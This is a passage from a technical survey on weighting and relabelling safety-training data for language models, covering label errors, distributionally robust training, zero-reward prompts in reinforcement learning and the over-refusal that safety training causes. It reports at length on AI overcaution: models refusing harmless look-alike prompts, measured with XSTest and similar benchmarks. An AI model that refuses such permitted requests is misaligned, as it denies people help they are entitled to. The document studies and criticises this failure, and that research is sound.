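Suppose the current model has a loss of 4.0 on both the wrongly labeled siege question and the disguised attack request. If the best possible model has a loss of 3.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second, the regret is only 0.2 on the first and 3.7 on the second. But a large network can memorize a wrong label, which brings the lowest achievable loss close to zero and makes regret no better than raw loss. Estimating that lowest loss with a reference model on held-out prompts, as with excess loss, guards against this.

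All these methods miss mistakes that annotators make consistently. If annotators label every question about medieval warfare as violence, the model can learn the rule, and its loss on those questions falls, so they don't look mislabelled. Before the model learns the rule, a learnability test would select those questions for training. Grouping the prompts doesn't help with such mistakes either, although swapping a tenth of the group labels in VAA had a small effect, which suggests that grouping tolerates scattered mistakes.

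Relabelling requires the weakest assumption, that a careful second reading is more accurate than the original label. If 2% of 100,000 prompts are mislabelled and all of them fall in the worst 5%, rereading those 5,000 prompts would catch all 2,000 mistakes, while rereading 5,000 random prompts would catch about 100. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At that rate, rereading 5,000 prompts would take about 80 hours.

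After relabelling, the tail's error rate is the reader's error rate on those prompts. If two students disagree 22% of the time and make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 13% of the time. One reader would cut the tail's error rate from 40% to 13%, and a majority vote of three would cut it to about 5%. Where the right answer is unclear even to experts, more votes won't help until the developer writes a clearer policy.

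The direct evidence for relabelling is positive but modest. Ferrao and colleagues trained a safety classifier on the same prompts twice, once with the original labels and once with the students' labels. Mean F1 on two outside datasets was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels, and it rose to 0.822 when they added the students' descriptions of what each user wanted. They didn't choose the prompts by loss or train a chat model, so the gain from relabelling the highest-loss prompts in a safety set could be larger or smaller.

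Trimming and relabelling also work well together. A developer who would trim 1% of 100,000 prompts has 1,000 to read, which would take one reader about 16 hours. The low-severity ones can stay out of training until someone reads them, but a person should read every prompt about weapons or suicide before the developer discards it.

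## Whether weights change what a large model learns

Even if every label is right, extra weight on a prompt may not change the final model. A large model can fit its whole training set, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that once the loss on every example is zero, minimizing the average loss no longer conflicts with minimizing the worst-case loss. Many different models may fit the training set equally well, and in simple cases the weights don't affect which one training produces.

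### Two prompts and a boundary

Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a danger score $x$ and refuses the prompt if $wx + c$ is positive. It has two training prompts, a harmful one at $x = 1$ and a harmless one at $x = -1$. The data are separable, meaning that some boundary puts every example on the correct side. If the harmful prompt has weight $v$ and the harmless one has weight 1, the loss of a confident model is close to

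$$v\,e^{-(w+c)} + e^{-(w-c)}$$

For a given $w$, the best $c$ is $\frac{1}{2}\log v$, which puts the boundary at $x = -\log v/(2w)$. With equal weights the boundary is at 0. With $v = 100$ and $w = 5$ it is at −0.46, so the model also refuses some prompts that look fairly harmless. But training can always reduce the loss further by increasing $w$. The boundary is at −0.05 when $w = 50$, and it approaches 0 as $w$ grows.

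Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why this happens to linear classifiers in general. On separable data, gradient descent with the usual logarithmic loss approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the extra copies don't change which examples are nearest. Wang and colleagues credit the proof for arbitrary positive weights to Xu, Ye and Ruan's *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

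Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, whose exponential tail eventually makes a constant factor such as $v$ negligible. If the loss instead fell in proportion to $1/(w+c)$ and $1/(w-c)$, the boundary in the example would settle at about −0.65 with $v = 100$, however long training continued. In their experiments on images, models trained with a weighted loss of this kind were up to 9% more accurate than models trained with the weighted standard loss.

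### Experiments with long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the model classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect. BERT showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it to recognize paraphrases.

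An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. In the two-prompt example, it would stop $w$ from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set had a lasting effect, so changing the number of distinct examples isn't always equivalent to changing their weights.

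Sagawa and colleagues found similar results with group DRO. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, in percent, after full training and after stopping early.

| Data | Average loss, full | Group DRO, full | Average loss, early stop | Group DRO, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs (BERT) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

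After full training, every model correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group. Group DRO gained almost nothing on two of the three datasets, but it gained 17 points on the bird photographs, even though both models classified every training example there correctly.

With strong regularization or early stopping, no model could fit all the training data, so the average-loss and group DRO objectives led to different compromises. Sagawa and colleagues reported that group DRO then improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points. The early-stopping results alone would overstate this gain, because stopping early made the average-loss model much worse on both sets of photographs. For BERT, only early stopping helped; a stronger L2 penalty left worst-group accuracy about the same or lower.

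### Two theoretical results

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the argument to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. Take a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

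The weights $q_i^{(t)}$ affect how much of each input $x_i$ each training step adds to the parameters, but every step is a combination of the same $n$ inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all $n$ targets. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as average-loss training from the same starting point.

Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If an L2 penalty is weak enough that the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the outputs differ from those of average-loss training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the weights matter only if the penalty makes the fit noticeably worse. The proofs assume no early stopping. They add that even with early stopping, other researchers' tests on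 real applications often found that reweighting did not significantly beat average-loss training.

In these proofs, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. An attacker that writes new prompts changes the training examples, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raise a different objection in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, and it applies even if the model doesn't fit all its training data. Suppose each prompt is a pass or a failure, with a loss of 0 or 1. The worst distribution in a KL ball moves weight from passes to failures, and the failure rate it can reach depends only on the original rate. The same is true of CVaR, which at $\alpha = 0.2$ turns a failure rate of 4% into 20% and one of 5% into 25%. The model with the lower average failure rate therefore also has the lower worst-case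 rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%.

This is a serious weakness for safety. If the 4% are all requests for weapons and the 5% are minor failures, DRO over individual prompts still ranks the first model higher. Severity scores would fix this, and groups could too. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the ambiguity set with assumptions about how the distribution can shift.

Training normally uses a smooth loss rather than a pass-or-fail one. For common smooth losses, Hu and colleagues prove that DRO still gives the best classifier for the training distribution, but only if the model can represent any function and training has access to the true distribution. For finite data and limited models with a single numerical output, they prove the weaker result that each DRO solution (strictly, each point where its gradient is zero) also solves average-loss training with a steeper loss.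 That solution can differ from the one that average-loss training would give with the original loss.

The pass-or-fail result also no longer holds when a model samples its responses. One model might fail 10% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. The second has the lower average failure rate, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 80%, compared with 10% for the first.

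### Why fine-tuning a language model may be different

These results are for classifiers, and the largest language model in the experiments was BERT, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models might be even less sensitive to weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports that earlier work found this. The best argument that weights still matter for language models is that developers stop fine-tuning them long before the weights lose their effect.

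Sagawa and colleagues note that developers usually fine-tune language models for a small, fixed number of passes because average accuracy soon levels off. Byrd and Lipton give three or four passes as typical for BERT, but with extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. The two-prompt example also settles slowly, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-w}$. Reaching $w = 10$ takes more than a hundred times as many steps as reaching $w = 5$, and the boundary is then still at −0.23.

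Many fine-tuning methods also have a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which can prevent it from fitting every example. When a prompt has many good answers, the loss on any one of them stays well above zero unless the model memorizes that answer. Weights made a difference in the 7-billion-parameter models trained with WARDEN and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment.

The sceptical argument still applies to prompts the model has already mastered. The gradient of $-\log p$ is roughly proportional to $1-p$, so a weight of 10 on a target with probability 99.9% has about the same effect as a weight of 1 on a target with probability 99%. A large severity weight on a direct request for a nerve agent will therefore change little unless other training starts to weaken the refusal.

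### Direct tests on newer language models

*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed weights can change what a language model retains. The method weights each example by $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss before fine-tuning and $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example at the median gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05.

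Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems with these weights. Accuracy on GSM8K was 0.8% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model kept 5.4% more accuracy on the kinds of data it had learned in pretraining. They call their method the opposite of DRO in spirit, and argue that DRO's emphasis on hard examples would encourage forgetting. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only weights that favor easy examples.

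*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a less favourable test. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would change the model, to select the 2.5% of training examples that should matter most. They then either doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them, keeping the order of the training data fixed.

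The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the selected examples to decline to answer, the model declined much more often after training. Rewriting them to encourage answers made it decline less often. The researchers report the same contrast for safety refusals.

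Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the data raises its share only to 4.9%, a much smaller shift than DRO can make. The examples were also chosen by estimated influence, not by loss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against DRO in particular, but it suggests that a developer should check the target responses before adjusting the weights.

Other recent work finds that the details of the weighting matter:

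- *DataFlex* lists a method that gives higher-loss samples larger weights and improved both convergence and overall performance, according to its 2026 survey of reweighting.
- *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that reweighting hurt when it computed the weights from raw gradients, and helped once it accounted for how the optimizer rescales gradients.
- *PriFT* (2026) weights individual tokens. Weights from the original pretrained model worked better than weights from the model being fine-tuned, which drifted quickly at the start of training.

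These results are strong evidence that example weights affect fine-tuned language models, but they don't establish that raising the weight of a dangerous prompt will reliably make the model safer on similar prompts.

### Prompts that give no gradient

Reinforcement learning has a separate problem, which can occur at the first step. If all of a prompt's sampled responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so extra weight on the prompt does nothing. This happens with Prompt-GDRO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that computes advantages in the same way. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because each reward still equals the mean, as the formula in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows.

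Prompts with rare failures are affected too. If a prompt draws an unsafe response 1% of the time, all 16 sampled responses are safe in 85% of groups. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the figure is 98%. A severity weight on such a prompt has an effect only in the few groups that include a failure.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that any KL penalty remains when the advantages vanish. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates, so they mainly limited how far the model moved from its starting point. If a developer's weight multiplies the penalty as well as the reward term, a large weight on a prompt that always draws unsafe responses could hold the model closer to its original unsafe behaviour.

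*COPO* (2025) points out that the problem tends to grow during training, as the model masters the easy prompts and keeps failing on the hard ones. DAPO, another training method, filters out prompts whose responses all have the same reward. In safety training, these would include the prompts on which the model always fails. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several alternatives, including RL-ZVP, which keeps such prompts and computes nonzero advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token.

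### Asymmetric prompt weighting

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in February, change the advantage itself. Let $r_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $\hat\rho$ be the share of correct responses to a prompt, and let $\hat\nabla_1$ and $\hat\nabla_0$ be the average directions that make the correct and wrong responses more likely. If the advantage is $\omega(\hat\rho)(r_i - \hat\rho)$, the prompt's update is

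$$\omega(\hat\rho)\,\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)\,\big(\hat\nabla_1 - \hat\nabla_0\big)$$

The factor in front of the last bracket is the prompt's effective weight. In GRPO, $\omega = 1/\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$, so the effective weight is $\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$, which is zero when every response is wrong.

One of their alternatives, Linear-R, uses $\omega = 1/\hat\rho$. The advantage of a wrong response is then $(0 - \hat\rho)/\hat\rho = -1$, and they keep this value when no response is correct. The update is then $-\hat\nabla_0$, which makes the sampled wrong responses less likely. Two other versions, Plateau-R and Sqrt-R, also keep a gradient on prompts with no correct response. The table gives the effective weights for 16 responses.

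| Method | None correct | 1 correct | 8 correct | 15 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Plateau-R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Linear-R | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Sqrt-R | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The new weights helped when the model initially solved almost no problems. On arithmetic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model began at about 2.5% correct and reached about 80% with Linear-R and Plateau-R, compared with 74% with GRPO. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results. When Heckel and colleagues set the advantage to zero for prompts with no correct responses, Plateau-R became less stable and did worse, though it still did better than GRPO.

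On GSM8K, the new weights gave only a small gain over GRPO. The Llama model started at 1.3% correct, so prompts with no correct responses would have dominated the updates. Heckel and colleagues therefore ignored those prompts for the first 50 to 100 steps. The new weights made no notable difference on two harder sets of mathematics problems, where supervised fine-tuning had already brought the models to 30–40% correct.

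Their theoretical model gives a reason for this pattern. In this model, GRPO's weights need the fewest updates to reach a target success rate under a fixed weight budget. Sqrt-R's weights are the fastest if sampling the responses needed to find a rare success matters more than the number of updates.

### When every response is unsafe

Heckel and colleagues tested only arithmetic and mathematics, so applying their method to safety is an extrapolation. If all 16 responses to a weapons request are unsafe, Linear-R still produces a gradient that the developer can multiply by a severity weight. But the gradient only discourages the sampled responses. If the model treated each complete response as a separate option, the lost probability would go mostly to the most likely alternatives, which for this prompt would also be unsafe. In a real network, similar responses share parameters, so discouraging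 some unsafe responses may discourage others too, but the model could also start producing gibberish.

Linear-R is a poor choice for rare failures. If one response in 16 is unsafe, the prompt's effective weight is 0.06, a quarter of its weight in GRPO. Plateau-R gives such a prompt the same weight as GRPO and still provides a gradient when every response is unsafe, so it would suit safety training better.

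Judge errors would also do more damage. If the judge wrongly scores every answer to a harmless question as harmful, GRPO ignores the prompt, while Linear-R gives it the maximum weight and pushes the model away from good answers. A developer should therefore have a person read some of the responses before training on prompts where the model appears to fail every time.

Supplying a safe target response, as with Prompt-GDRO, is more direct for prompts that really fail every time. A person can write a safe reply to a weapons request in a minute, whereas in mathematics, finding a correct solution may be the whole difficulty. Once the model gives a safe reply in even one of 16 attempts, GRPO has a gradient again and extra weight on the prompt can take effect.

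## Whether weighting harmful prompts makes models refuse harmless ones

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so if training covers only harmful prompts, no other model can reach a lower loss. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless.

Let $r_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. If the target response to every harmful prompt is a refusal, the loss is $-\log r_\theta(x)$. For an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains only harmful prompts,

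$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[-\log r_\theta(x)\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

and a model that refuses everything reaches zero. A larger radius doesn't change this, because a KL ball centred on harmful prompts never gives weight to a harmless one. A model that refuses the harmful prompts and answers all others also reaches zero, but nothing in the objective favors it over the model that refuses everything.

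In practice, training a model to refuse harmful prompts can make it refuse many harmless ones too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 harmful political prompts, with refusals as the targets. On three general safety benchmarks, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also went from refusing 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts to refusing 74%, although most of those prompts have nothing to do with politics.

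Most developers also train on harmless prompts, so weighting the harmful ones changes the mixture. If a training set has 900 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, the harmful ones have 10% of the weight in an ordinary average. A ninefold weight raises their share to half. In general, $m$ harmful prompts with weight $w$ among $n$ harmless ones have an effective share of $wm/(wm+n)$. A tenfold weight would raise a share of 5.1%, the safety share in Olmo 3's Instruct data, to 35%.

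Exponential weights can unintentionally shift the mixture this far. At a temperature of 1, if harmful prompts have a loss 2.2 higher than harmless prompts, each harmful prompt gets about nine times as much weight.

### Why the damage falls on look-alikes

Take a group of prompts that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that a share $\pi$ of them are harmful. The model has to refuse all of them with the same probability $r$, and its weighted loss is

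$$-w\pi \log r - (1-\pi)\log(1-r)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best refusal probability:

$$r^* = \frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

| Harmful share of the group | Refusals at equal weights | Refusals at a ninefold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

A request for a cake recipe is in the top row because no harmful prompt looks like it, so the model answers it at any weight. A question about how to kill something might be in the third row. If the model always gives its most likely response, it switches abruptly to refusing every prompt in that group once the weight exceeds nine.

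Longer training can remove this effect when some boundary separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not here, because no parameters can make the model refuse one prompt and answer another that looks the same to it. The model has to learn to tell the prompts apart, which splits the group into smaller ones whose shares of harmful prompts are closer to 0 or 1.

Models often seem to sort prompts by their words. Röttger and colleagues attribute needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts too strongly to particular words or phrases. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports trouble with harmless prompts that contain words such as "bomb". In an example from Kim and Kim's *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

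Larger models should be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that balancing safety against false refusals was harder in smaller models, and that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety. But when Kim and Kim fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary refusals, it still complied with only half of XSTest's harmless prompts.

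### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, 25 for each of ten ways that a harmless prompt can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game or about a fictional character's private details. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions made with small edits, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. These show whether a model does well on the harmless prompts only because it answers everything.

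Röttger and colleagues read every response and classed it as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that mention a safe context, such as a game. After they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so fine-tuning alone can't explain an over-refusal rate.

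*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test. It counts a response as over-refusal when the model declines to help even though a safe and plausible answer exists. In one borderline prompt, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. Automatic generation could let some harmful prompts in. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a human-filtered subset of 962 prompts. Its classifier labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count against the model.

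Tests for over-refusal may be getting too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated.

*RefusalBench* (2026) covers a narrower area, requests from biological research, and separates benign prompts from more sensitive ones. Its benign tier has only 12 prompts, with five trials of each. A model that refused five of the 12 every time would have a 41.7% refusal rate, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the test includes.

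Ordinary capability tests miss over-refusal because they contain few prompts that look dangerous. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compared a LLaMA model fine-tuned on general instructions with one also trained on 2,000 safety examples. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | No safety examples | 2,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.2 | 77.1 |
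| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 30.2 | 33.0 |

The second model gave needlessly cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, although the figures above show no harm from the safety data.

Counting refusals on typical prompts can understate how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful. In Meta's tests, Llama 2 falsely refused only about 0.05% of prompts in the general helpfulness set, but a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". If 1% of a chatbot's prompts are borderline and the model refuses half of them, the overall refusal rate is only 0.5%, but nurses, crime novelists and locksmiths may get most of those refusals.

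### More safety data and harder safety data

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough to make the model much less harmful, but it refused harmless prompts more often as the number of safety examples rose. The researchers suspect that the safety data contained too few harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

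Meta ran a larger version of this experiment for Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and used 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples in the reinforcement learning stage. With more safety data, safety improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals increased on both the general and the borderline prompts.

An experiment by Kim and Kim complicates the conclusion that more safety data means more refusals. They took safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and wrote three versions of the target responses: only a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), only the reason for refusing, and both. They mixed 256 to 2,048 of these examples with 1,024 general instructions. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning on these mixtures.

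| Safety examples | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 39 | 71 |
| 512 | 32 | 37 | 75 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 35 | 70 |

Increasing the safety data eightfold cut compliance with harmless prompts by two-thirds when the training responses were bare refusal statements, but made almost no difference when they gave only reasons for refusing. All these models complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts in two standard tests, so the higher compliance with harmless prompts didn't come from a general loss of caution. Models trained on reasons that named the requested action complied with 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 66% for models trained on generic reasons.

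The pattern was less clear on other models. As the number of reason-only examples rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance fell from 65% to 54% on Qwen, from 68% to 60% on Gemma and from 75% to 68% on Mistral. With 512 examples, the Mistral model trained on reasons alone complied with 12% of one set of malicious instructions, compared with 3% for the model trained on both parts. The wording of the target response still seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples.

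Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data instead. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful responses, plus enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the total. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at the 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The test had only 34 prompts, so the rise at 60% is only two more refusals and could easily be chance. The earlier fall from 11 refusals to two is more convincing, although the models given more general data probably also trained for more steps.

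The same project had earlier produced similar evidence by accident. The team greatly increased the number of refusals in the training data but kept the amount of general data fixed, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

*DataRx* tested different shares of safety data while fine-tuning two models on school arithmetic, and also found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. But some additions of safety data made the models less safe, so a developer can't assume that adding more will always make a model safer and less helpful.

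There is less evidence about hard prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues generated their training refusals by instructing the model to refuse and keeping only the refusals. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to refuse about 20% of the prompts, which may have been the hardest. They dropped these prompts from one version of the dataset and paired them with neutral refusals written for other prompts in another. Both versions also included harmless prompts with answers from another model. Including the prompts that the model had failed to refuse raised over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 25.2%.

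The difference could come from the borrowed refusals rather than from training on hard prompts, since Kim and Kim found that generic wording makes over-refusal worse. It also disappeared when the model itself wrote the answers to the harmless prompts. Over-refusal was then 5.2% without the failed prompts and 4.4% with them.

### Changing the weights alone

All of these experiments changed the training data, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of weighting. Adding harmful prompts, unlike raising the weight on existing ones, introduces new wordings that the model may then learn to refuse wherever they appear.

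WARDEN comes closer to a controlled test because it changes only the weights. Two of its models refused far more harmless queries than before, while others refused fewer. A larger effective share of harmful prompts can't explain the increases, because WARDEN's weights within a batch add up to 1 at a given temperature, so harmful prompts as a whole gain no weight relative to harmless ones.

Two other explanations are possible. High-loss prompts usually have larger gradients, so moving weight towards them can train the model more strongly to refuse even when the total weight stays the same. The hardest harmful prompts may also be the ones that most resemble harmless prompts, so the extra weight would fall on prompts the model is likely to confuse with harmless ones.

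Severity weights on individual prompts don't normally add up to a fixed total, so they would also shift the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. A developer can avoid this by rescaling the weights so that harmful prompts keep the same total weight. To measure the remaining effect, the developer could train on identical data with several sets of weights, ideally several times per set, and run XSTest on each model.

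### Adding harmless look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. WildJailbreak includes such prompts, and Llama 3's developers added borderline prompts for the same reason. *FalseReject* (2025) fine-tunes pretrained models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from its own dataset of such prompts. Its baselines use only general data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of these prompts from that of having any safety data.

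López-Ávila and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They turned harmful political prompts into pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data reduced the refusal rate on held-out harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, and on their harmful counterparts from 91.9% to 87.7%.

On 1,539 harmless and 1,539 harmful prompts, the model answered about 443 more of the harmless ones and failed to refuse about 64 more of the harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. If harmless requests near the boundary are a hundred times as common as harmful ones in deployment, the ratio there would be about 700 to one. That would be a very good trade for requests to write insults, but it might be a very bad one for requests about nerve agents.

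Adding harmless look-alikes also reduced safety in Gupta, Shah and Zhang's experiment, undoing more than half of the reduction in successful attacks. Developers probably have to run tests to find how many look-alikes to include. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations, with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 over-refusal examples, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. Sampling ordinary traffic would yield a much lower proportion of look-alikes.

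Look-alikes can also form a group of their own in the ambiguity set. In this invented example, a cautious model has a low loss on ordinary harmless prompts and a high loss on the look-alikes:

| Group | Share of harmless prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | – | 0.3 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0.2 |
| Look-alikes | 2% | 1.6 |

If all the harmless prompts are in one group, its mean loss is 0.23, so group DRO puts its weight on the harmful prompts and makes the model even more cautious. If the look-alikes have their own group, that group has the highest loss by a wide margin, so training moves the model towards answering them. Refusing everything is then no longer optimal, because it would give the look-alikes a very high loss.

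Failure rates, however, are easier to compare across these groups than raw loss, because good answers vary more than refusals do. If a harmful response is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer could minimize $\max\{10 f_H, f_L\}$, where $f_H$ is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response and $f_L$ is the share of look-alikes that the model refuses. Where training can trade one kind of failure for the other, it would settle near $f_L = 10 f_H$, for example with 1% harmful responses and 10% needless refusals. None of the experiments above tests this, because their developers fixed the proportion of look-alikes in advance.

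### A separate loss for harmless prompts

Another approach keeps harmless prompts out of the worst case altogether. The objective then has two parts:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right] \; + \; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

$B$ is a fixed distribution of harmless prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before safety training and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second part. The weight on $B$ doesn't fall when the prompts in $\mathcal{Q}$ get harder. If the original model almost always answers a prompt in $B$ and the new model almost always refuses it, the KL divergence is very large, so a model that refuses everything incurs a large penalty.

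The penalty directly protects only prompts like those in $B$. Distributional adversarial training includes a similar term, yet Llama's compliance on XSTest fell by 20 percentage points. The penalty also preserves any needless refusals the original model had.

López-Ávila and colleagues use a KL penalty of this kind on all their harmless prompts, and their results depended strongly on the responses in $B$. When they replaced another model's answers with verified answers from Qwen itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but harmful responses became slightly more common. Training measures the KL divergence along the written response, so the penalty probably preserves the model's behaviour best when the model would write that response itself.

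López-Ávila and colleagues also tried about 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording. These reduced over-refusal too, but their effect on safety is unclear, because the researchers report in one place that unsafe responses became rarer and in another that they became more common.

Safety training can cause less over-refusal than it did in the run with only harmful prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues cite published results for ThinkSafe, the method they built on, which trains the same Qwen model on a broad range of harmful prompts, with responses the model wrote itself. The resulting model gives unsafe responses an average of 5.6% of the time across the three safety benchmarks and refuses 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training on political prompts alone reduced unsafe responses to 0.1%, but the model then refused 74% of the harmless prompts.

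### Rewarding safe partial help

The refuse-everything solution depends on a loss that treats refusal as the ideal response to a harmful prompt. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in 2025, drops that assumption and scores each response for safety and helpfulness, instead of deciding from the prompt alone whether the model should refuse.

Suppose the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A stranger asks how burglars get past a common type of lock, and a judge gives these invented scores:

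| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General weaknesses of the lock and how to secure it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Step-by-step instructions for opening it | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Refusing everything is no longer optimal, even if the ambiguity set contains only prompts like this one, because a safe and somewhat useful response gets a higher reward than a refusal. The model also loses less reward when it misjudges the user, because a locksmith who gets the middle response has at least part of an answer.

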